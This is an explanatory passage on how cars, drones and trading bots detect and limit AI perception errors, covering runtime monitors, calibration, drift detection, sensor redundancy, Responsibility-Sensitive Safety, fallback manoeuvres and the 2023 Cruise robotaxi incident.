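The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example of automated selling that led to more automated selling. It happened before trading firms could use today's deep networks. According to the US market regulators' joint report, a fund used a simple program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

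There was very little demand, although high trading volume made it look strong. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, until a five-second trading pause stopped the slide. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest but recovered most of that by the close. A British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same futures market, though his share of the blame for the crash is disputed.

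Neural networks could make this kind of feedback more likely if many firms used similar ones. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that firms may settle on the same best design and train it on the same data. As more money followed one strategy, its returns would shrink, and firms would have to borrow more to keep up their profits. A smaller shock could then force them to sell. Hall described this as a possible future risk and said he was not seeing it in the market at the time. He also accepted that AI traders might turn out as varied as human ones.

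The Alpha Arena results offer some support for that more hopeful view. Given identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily. But these models came from different companies. Thousands of customers who connect the same model to the same news feed would be much more likely to trade alike, and Wang and Saxena warn that a single false post could then move many accounts in the same direction at once. Their experiments measured the decisions of individual trading systems, so the effect on a real market is still unknown.

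## Detecting a perception error before acting on it

A car, drone or trading bot can avoid acting on a perception error only if the error is detected in time. To detect these errors, engineers often use a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the system and can override it. The monitor has no access to the correct answer, so it checks for indirect signs of error, such as a low confidence score, input unlike the training data or conflicting readings from two sensors.

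### Confidence scores that match reality

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the objects it reports with a score of about 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should really be there. Researchers test this by sorting detections into bins by score and calculating

calibration error = sum over all bins of (bin's share of detections × |average score − share correct|).

Suppose half of a detector's reports have an average score of 0.9 but only 70 per cent are correct, while the other half have an average score of 0.4 and 40 per cent are correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

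Engineers can correct the scores without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number, which they choose using labelled images outside the training set. Dividing by 2 would lower the classifier's earlier probability of 0.95 for "open lane" to 0.82. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces each score with the share of similar-scoring detections that were correct, while keeping the scores in the same order.

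Both methods assume that new images resemble the labelled ones. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when new images differ. The table shows calibration errors for two detectors.

| Detector and test | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, familiar conditions | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
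| Camera, corrupted images | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Camera, trained in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Lidar, familiar conditions | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Lidar, corrupted data | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression removed about two-thirds of the camera detector's error in familiar conditions, but the remaining error more than doubled on corrupted images. Checking how closely each detection resembled the training data helped only slightly on corrupted images and more when the city changed.

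A well-calibrated detector can still miss objects, because calibration is calculated only from the objects it reports. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment with foggy street images in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but fog still made the detector's bounding boxes less accurate. A detection threshold tuned on clear images does not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog.

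### Networks that disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train from different random starting points and run on the same input. If five networks give a possible pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Five scores of 0.58 have the same average but a standard deviation of zero, so the planner can treat the first set of scores as more doubtful. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, which is run several times on the same input with a different random set of units switched off each time.

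Neither method guarantees an error rate. Both rely on the networks making different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images have the same gaps. If none of them has learned to recognise a coned-off freeway lane, they may all classify it as open.

In Beemelmanns and colleagues' test, an ensemble of six camera networks had a higher calibration error than one uncorrected network (9.1 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent) and was less accurate. The software that combined the six networks' results tended to merge neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones, into one, so the combining step caused at least part of the problem.

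Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared ensembles and dropout with a small network trained to recognise dangerous plans. A plan counted as dangerous if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user. The researchers measured how often each method rated a random dangerous plan as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On a planner called UniAD, the small network scored 90 per cent, an ensemble of five planners about 82 per cent and dropout 64 per cent.

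The specialised monitor reads the planner's internal data, so it may miss some of what the planner misses. In 11 to 21 per cent of the dangerous cases, the planner had not detected the object at all, and a simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these cases than of the others.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input compares each new image with the training data. A common method represents each training image as a point in a space of features, then estimates how densely the points cluster in each region. Engineers might set the detector to raise an alarm when a new image lies in a sparser region than 99 per cent of the training images. About 1 per cent of familiar images will then cause a false alarm, as long as ordinary input keeps resembling the training data.

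There is no matching guarantee that the alarm will catch errors. Xiong and colleagues cite a survey which points out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. The alarm may go off for a lorry in an unusual colour that the network detects perfectly, but not when the network misses an ordinary-looking pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends also monitoring the sensors, the flow of data, the network's delay and its output.

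A car can also check its own recent predictions. If it predicts where another vehicle will be in one second, it can measure the error a second later. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats a lasting change in these errors as a sign of unfamiliar traffic. A standard way to detect such a change is CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence:

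new total = max(0, old total + ln(g ÷ f)).

Here f is the likelihood of the latest error in familiar traffic, and g is its likelihood in unfamiliar traffic. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h. If the errors are independent and the engineers know f and g, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h checks. The delay before a true alarm is roughly h divided by the average evidence each check adds.

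Suppose a car makes ten checks a second, each adding 0.5 to the total on average once the traffic becomes unfamiliar. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the threshold h must be about 10.5, and detection takes 2.1 seconds. For one false alarm per 1,000 hours, h must be 17.4, and detection takes 3.5 seconds. Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer adds only 1.4 seconds to the delay, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 28 metres in that time.

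*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports that prediction errors in ordinary traffic switch between lower and higher levels. A monitor that expects a single level could mistake a busy but familiar junction for an unfamiliar one.

### Margins with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers collect n such predictions, measure how far each was from the pedestrian's actual position and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate α, the margin is the error at position

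(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 199 predictions of a pedestrian's position and α = 0.05, the error bound is the 190th smallest error. If it is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps the vehicle out of a circle of that radius around the predicted position. The pedestrian will be inside the circle at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the network is poor, because larger errors produce a larger circle. A trading bot can use the same method to put a range around a forecast, and trade only if the whole range would be profitable.

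The guarantee is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the cases were at night, a margin could cover 98 per cent of pedestrians by day and only 68 per cent at night and still reach 95 per cent overall. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) reduced this kind of spread in coverage for stock forecasts from 20.2 to 4.4 percentage points by scaling each margin to that forecast's estimated unreliability.

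The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, because the method assumes that past and new cases come from the same distribution. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) presents a robust version for planning among moving people and vehicles, which remained safe under several kinds of shift in simulation. Robust methods generally widen the margin to cover shifts up to a certain size, so they can still fail under a larger shift.

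*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists other remedies, including adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the working error rate after every case:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the true result fell outside the margin and 0 if it did not. With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the next margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance at one miss in 20, so the long-run miss rate stays near the target even as conditions change. But the margin widens only after a miss, and on the road that miss could be a collision.

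### Market models that go out of date

A trading firm usually has more time to notice that its model has gone wrong, but the change can be harder to detect. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys methods for detecting virtual drift, in which the inputs change, and real drift, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes. The hedging networks that Zernikov tested were exposed to real drift in 2022, when option prices stopped reacting as usual to falls in the index.

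A monitor that examines only the inputs cannot detect real drift if the inputs look the same as before, because anything it calculates from them, including the model's own uncertainty, will look the same too. Sanderink proved this limit and illustrated it with a standard set of images. On the ranking measure that Xiong and colleagues used, combined uncertainty scores reached 95.5 per cent when the images were corrupted, but exactly 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the images were unchanged and the labels were altered.

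Sanderink then tested a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks linked to AI. The model's uncertainty scores identified bad days only slightly better than chance, at about 55 per cent. A rule based on expected market volatility scored 45 per cent, and an index of the model's recent accuracy scored 72 per cent.

Monitoring accuracy means waiting for outcomes, which took 20 trading days for the model's main forecasts. Sanderink shortened the wait by checking forecasts before the 20 days were up. A CUSUM monitor of these partial results scored 80 per cent, and the partial results signalled trouble a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower accuracy measure.

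Better detection did not improve the strategy's performance. The version that stopped trading when recent accuracy was low had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the version that always traded. Its largest loss in a crisis was only slightly smaller, at 6.7 per cent instead of 7.4. It also missed profits because it stayed out of the market nearly half the time. These results come from simulations on historical data, and the model used decision trees instead of a neural network, but the limit on monitors that check only the inputs applies to both kinds of model.

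Detection results can look much better when researchers create the drift themselves. The monitor in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) detected a change in all 810 simulated trading trials. The researchers set its alarm level on one stretch of stable data and measured false alarms on another, which is sound practice. But they inserted a change at a known time in every trial, and real markets may drift more slowly or in several ways at once. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that relying on one detection method leaves unknown blind spots.

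### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that catches nearly every failure can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 leads to a dangerous perception error. The monitor catches 95 per cent of these bad frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of good ones. In a million frames there are 100 bad ones, of which it catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct is

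95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

The table shows how far the false-alarm rate has to fall before alarms become trustworthy, for a camera that records ten frames a second.

| False alarms on good frames | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 3.6 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 0.36 |

Whether an alarm is useful depends on the response. If a miss is 99 times as bad as needless braking, an alarm must be right at least 1 per cent of the time to justify braking hard. One that is right 0.94 per cent of the time falls just short, but could still justify slowing gently. A trading bot can respond more freely, since skipping 1 per cent of its trades because of false alarms loses it only about 1 per cent of its profit. For cars, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts needless interventions as lost availability,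 because the perception system is out of use each time.

Xiong and colleagues' tests illustrate the base-rate problem. On recorded drives, about 8 per cent of UniAD's plans were dangerous. When the researchers set the monitor to catch half of these, 63 per cent of its alarms were correct. In simulated scenarios designed to be hazardous, half of the plans were dangerous, and 95 per cent of alarms were correct at the same setting. The proportion rose because dangerous plans were more common, even though the monitor's score for telling dangerous plans from safe ones was slightly lower in the simulation, at 87 per cent instead of 90.

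The monitor also performed poorly when the researchers counted whole incidents instead of frames. Across four planners, it caught 34 to 54 per cent of dangerous incidents at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes. Catching 71 to 84 per cent meant a false alarm every 30 seconds. A driverless taxi could not brake that often. The test driving lasted only 50 minutes, too little to measure a more realistic rate such as one false alarm an hour.

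In the simulation, braking to a stop after an alarm reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the alarms came early enough to help. But the scenarios were all hazardous, so the result gives little idea of how often the monitor would stop a car unnecessarily.

### Comparing one sensor with another

A system can also check one sensor against another. A car can compare the objects its camera detects with those its lidar detects, and treat any object that only one of them detects as uncertain. The contact switches that Amazon left off its MK30 drones could have provided a check on the lidar's false height readings.

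The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two channels misses a hazard with probability p = 0.0001. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.0001² = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. If a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that defeats both, the probability is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail | Compared with independent channels |
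|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00000001 | 1 time |
| 0.1% | 0.00000011 | 11 times |
| 1% | 0.00000101 | 101 times |
| 5% | 0.00000501 | 501 times |

When 5 per cent of failures are shared, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) makes the same point about pairs of neural networks, using the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.05 has almost the same effect as the 5 per cent of shared failures in this example.

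Shared causes of error are easy to overlook. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift objects to the wrong position while each sensor still appears healthy. A lidar misaligned by 1 degree shifts an object 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to one side. Similarly, a trading bot that required two news sources would have accepted the false tariff story in April 2025, because both CNBC and Reuters carried it.

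Using different kinds of sensors reduces the problem but, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), cannot eliminate it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives bad weather as an example. Heavy rain impairs both cameras and lidar, but their errors may differ, with the camera missing a real object and the lidar reporting one that does not exist.

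The planner then needs a rule for handling the disagreement. If it reacts when either sensor reports an object, it rarely misses one but reacts to both sensors' false alarms. If it reacts only when both report an object, it avoids most false alarms, but in the example above the probability of a miss rises to about 0.0002, twice that of a single sensor.

Independence would also make safety easier to prove. Suppose a company wants no more than one dangerous miss per billion hours. Testing the whole car would take more than a billion hours, which the 2017 paper equates to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If a dangerous miss requires two independent channels to fail within the same hour, each channel can fail about once per 32,000 hours. Mobileye argues that testing the channels separately takes tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. But those tests would not prove that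 the channels fail independently, and showing that joint failures are rare enough could again require an enormous amount of driving.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla rejects this approach and relies on cameras alone. Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI in 2019, pointed out that year that people drive using their eyes and that roads suit human vision. In January 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, similarly argued that "the cameras have enough information already" and that the remaining task is to interpret it better, according to New India Abroad.

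Tesla's best argument is that cheap sensors lead to a larger fleet, which encounters more rare scenes. Miller estimates that in 2019 Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 worth. By then, Tesla had collected data from over a billion miles of driving, and Waymo from about 10 million. Tesla's fleet had an 80 per cent chance of encountering a kind of scene that occurs once per billion kilometres, and Waymo's had a 1.6 per cent chance. Tesla would still have to notice such a scene, save it and use it in training.

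The cost advantage has shrunk since then. Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system is cheaper than earlier ones, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says a solid-state lidar costs $500. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car may soon cost around $60,000, which would make a Tesla about $20,000 cheaper (*Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026).

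When a car's lidar disagrees with its cameras, the disagreement can warn that the cameras are wrong, and a car without lidar loses that warning. Elon Musk argues that extra sensors make cars less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*. The question is legitimate, since every rule for settling a disagreement trades misses against false alarms. But a network can learn to give less weight to whichever sensor provides little information at that moment, as Bijelic and colleagues showed in real fog and snow.

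Waymos have carried passengers on freeways, although Musk had said that sensor conflict prevented them from driving on highways. When Waymos entered closed lanes, the company did not name sensor conflict as a cause.

The argument for using several kinds of sensor is that AI cannot recover information the cameras never captured. In a talk reported by Electrek, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing but the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian. Dolgov accepts that cameras alone could roughly match a human driver. But he argues that driverless cars need to be far safer than that, and that with weak sensing, safety stops improving well before it reaches that level. Much of the dispute is therefore about how safe a driverless car should be.

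Supporters of mixed sensors disagree about how to use them. Dolgov describes Waymo's sensors as complementary, "not backups to each other", and the company's software fuses them into one view. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a different approach, in which the company built one test car that drives with cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar, and plans to combine the two systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) supports this separation, because mud on a camera can impair a fused system but doesn't affect a separate radar and lidar channel. Separate channels check each other better, although fusion can recover more from several weak signals.

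Tesla's robotaxi hours are some evidence that darkness is a problem for its cameras. On 2 October 2026 Tesla moved the service's closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., still earlier than the midnight closing time at launch. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) presents lidar as the solution. Lidar would probably help because it supplies its own light, but small animals are hard for lidar to detect too. At 40 metres, laser rows separated by 0.2 degrees are 14 centimetres apart, so a kitten might reflect only one of them.

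Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Miller cites two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas failed to detect white lorries against a bright sky. Both crashes happened before Tesla dropped radar, so those cars were not camera-only. The crashes in glare, fog and dust that NHTSA is investigating are more relevant, but no matched group of Teslas with lidar exists for comparison.

Accounts conflict on whether Teslas became safer after the company removed radar. Musk says they did. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that crashes and near misses increased. The Post based its report on interviews with former employees, test drivers, safety officials and others. Neither account includes crash rates that outsiders could check.

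Comparing the two fleets would not settle the matter either. According to Electrek, Waymo has driven 220 million driverless miles and Tesla 380,000. A fleet would need to drive about 3 million miles without a given type of serious crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that such crashes happen less than once per million miles. That is roughly eight times Tesla's total. The companies also differ in their maps, software and service areas, so even a clear difference in crash rates could have causes other than the sensors.

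The most useful evidence would come from recording the same drives with cameras, lidar and radar, then having separate teams build the best camera-only and mixed systems they can from the recordings. Axios reports that Waymo tried removing sensors when training its models and found that visibility became far worse, but the company designed those models to use all three sensor types and has an interest in the result. Independent testers would report dangerous misses separately for darkness, glare, fog and clear daylight. They would also count how often lidar or radar corrected a camera error and how often it introduced one, which would directly test Musk's argument.

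## Automatic limits and fallback manoeuvres in cars and drones

No check catches every perception error, so engineers also restrict what a car or drone is allowed to do. For instance, a drone may have to stay within a set boundary, and a car may have to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. These limits are simple enough to test thoroughly, but most still rely on measurements that can be wrong.

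### Handing control to a simpler system

Aviation engineers call the basic design run-time assurance. A complex function, such as a neural network that plans a drone's path, normally has control. A runtime monitor compares the drone's state with a set of limits and, if the drone is about to break one, switches control to a simpler backup. The standards body ASTM first set out the design for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), known as F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents it as an alternative to proving a complex function safe in advance. It allows for functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including most neural networks.

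The monitor has to switch while the backup can still cope. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 8 metres per second, the switch takes 0.3 seconds and the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs

8 × 0.3 + 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10.4 metres.

A monitor that switches at 10 metres is too late, while one that switches at 20 will interrupt many harmless flights.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but says the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. That is true only if the monitor's input is sound. If the network misses a wall and the monitor relies on the network's list of obstacles, the monitor will not switch to the fallback.

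There is also little time to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* considers a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

### A following distance that depends on good measurements

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that following the rules is meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a theorem. The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap of

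v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, w the speed of the front car and t the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B, and that the rear car accelerates by at most a during its response time and then brakes by at least b.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is

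10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

If the gap falls below 22 metres, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. The proof shows that it then never hits the front car if the assumptions hold. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 5 metres less and the rear car hits it at 7.7 metres per second. Designers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then have to be 47 metres. The Mobileye paper rejects this assumption because traffic could not flow normally with such large gaps.

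A car that responds more slowly also needs a larger gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to cars that offload some of their computing to remote machines. If offloading raised the response time to 1 second, the minimum gap would grow from 22 to 36 metres.

The proof covers decisions but not sensing. The table shows what happens when the perception system estimates the gap as 22 metres and the front car's speed as 20 metres per second, and the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows.

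| Perception error | Actual gap | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 m | 22 m | No collision |
| Gap overestimated by 2 m | 20 m | 22 m | Hits at 4.9 m/s |
| Front car is really travelling at 15 m/s | 22 m | 32.9 m | Hits at 11.5 m/s |

If perception misses the front car altogether, there is no distance to check.

One remedy is to act on the worst situation consistent with the measurements. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) proves that this keeps a system safe if perception meets a stated contract. If the contract is that the measured gap is never more than 2 metres too long, the car in the example keeps a measured gap of 24 metres. An overestimate of 3 metres breaks the contract, and the proof no longer applies. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) accounts for failed detections by calculating that travel is very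 likely, rather than certain, to be safe.

RSS also requires assumptions about people hidden from the car's sensors. When a car passes parked vehicles, the assumption may be that nobody will come out from behind them faster than a set speed, since the car could hardly move without such a limit. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out faster than that.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. It has far more field evidence behind it than the other safeguards. The main source is PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often than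 cars without it. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023.

Researchers do not know how far each car drove in traffic, so PARTS compared relevant crashes with crashes that the system should not affect. For example, if cars without automatic braking had 100 relevant crashes for every 100 others, and cars with it had 51 for every 100 others, the reduction would be 49 per cent.

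The benefit is larger for serious crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55.3 per cent reduction in front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Late braking would help explain this. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle and slows at 8 metres per second squared, it still hits the obstacle, but at 8.1 metres per second and with 71 per cent less kinetic energy.

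For pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 8.5 per cent. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10 per cent, but there were too few of these crashes for the estimate to be reliable. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, often enter the road from the side and are hard to detect at night, so the system may react too late or not at all.

The PARTS data showed only whether a car was built with the system, not whether it was on when the car crashed. If some drivers had switched it off, the system works better than these figures suggest. Neither study was designed to measure needless braking, one of the system's main drawbacks, so the figures show only its benefit.

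### Limits on conditions, and where to stop

A company can also keep its cars out of conditions that their perception systems handle badly, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars' use of faster roads at times of flood risk. A speed cap that changes with the weather is less drastic than a ban. In the earlier fog example, a detection range of 41 metres meant the car had to stay below about 65 kilometres per hour. If the range fell to 20 metres, the cap would drop to 43 kilometres per hour.

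If the car judges visibility with the same cameras that the fog impairs, it may leave its speed cap too high. Weather stations avoid this problem but can miss a local fog bank. Map limits can keep the car out of a known construction zone, but not one that a crew set up an hour ago.

When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. A stopped car can still block an ambulance or a junction, as Waymos did during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025.

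Cruise (2024), in a filing with California's utilities commission, published a technical report that the consultancy Exponent had written for it. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, and the report includes its ranking of fallbacks by how much driving ability remains:

| State | What the car does |
|---|---|
| DS1 | Continues working and gets serviced later |
| DS2 | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns to the depot |
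| DS3 | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Stops quickly in its lane |

Reaching a safer place to stop relies more on perception. To pull over, a car must find the edge of the road and check for cyclists, parked cars and people on the way there. It can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes, but drivers behind may run into it.

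### Fences, return flights, landings and parachutes for drones

A geofence is a boundary in software that a drone must not cross, often with a maximum height. The drone has to react early enough to stop before the boundary. With a half-second delay and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and 128 metres from 30. Wind and position error increase the margin needed. A geofence normally relies on the drone's own position estimate, so false satellite signals could lead the drone across the boundary while its software still places it inside.

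Many drones return home when the radio link fails or the battery runs low. They typically climb to a set height and fly straight back. The crane that Amazon's drones hit in Arizona reached 60 metres, so a drone returning at that height would have to detect the crane or fly higher. The drone also needs enough battery to fly home against the wind. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in 200 seconds in still air, but takes 600 seconds against a 10-metre-per-second headwind.

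A controlled landing avoids the flight home. A drone that descends from 60 metres at 3 metres per second and slows to 0.7 metres per second for the last 10 metres lands in about 31 seconds. Because the final stage is slow, the drone touches down gently even if the ground is a metre higher than expected. The drone still has to find a clear spot and avoid drifting sideways.

A parachute can help when the motors or flight controls have failed. If it takes 2 seconds to trigger and open, a hovering drone first falls

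½ × 9.81 × 2² ≈ 20 metres,

ignoring air resistance, and needs some further height to slow down. From 10 metres, the drone would hit the ground at 14 metres per second before the parachute opened. If a person had to notice the failure and press a button, and that took another 2 seconds, the drone would fall 78 metres first. That would use up most of the 122 metres (400 feet) that US rules generally allow small drones.

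A 10-kilogram drone under an open parachute of 5 square metres descends at roughly 4.6 metres per second and lands with about 110 joules of energy, compared with 5,900 for an unbraked fall from 60 metres. But nobody is steering it, so a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it about 70 metres during a 40-metre descent, perhaps onto a road.

A parachute can also depend on the sensor that caused the emergency. If the software blocked the parachute whenever lidar indicated that the drone was on the ground, the false readings that stopped the motors of two Amazon drones in Oregon would also have blocked the parachute.

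### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Cruise's commissioned technical report and Koopman's analysis of it give this sequence:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
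|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane as it accelerates through about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane when the car is 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
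| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres further on |

The first mistakes were in prediction and planning. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It sped up while she was in its lane because its learned prediction model correctly forecast that she would leave in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

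The robotaxi's perception failed after the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Its tracking of her became intermittent within a second, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her itself. It braked only because it detected that something occupied the space ahead.

The collision software then used the latest tracking data to determine where the impact had occurred. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of all but the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

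The car reached 7.7 mph during the pullover. A camera on the left captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and one rear wheel turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction in the car, so it stopped. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

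That last stop took three seconds. Cruise's commissioned technical report describes it as immediate, but Koopman points out that the system state involved requires gradual slowing. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from 7.7 mph would have taken 0.7 seconds.

The report says that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with the report's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, which left the car 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan hit her. The report's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The report also concedes that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact. Because Cruise commissioned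 the report and redacted parts of it, the findings that count against the company are more credible than those that excuse it.

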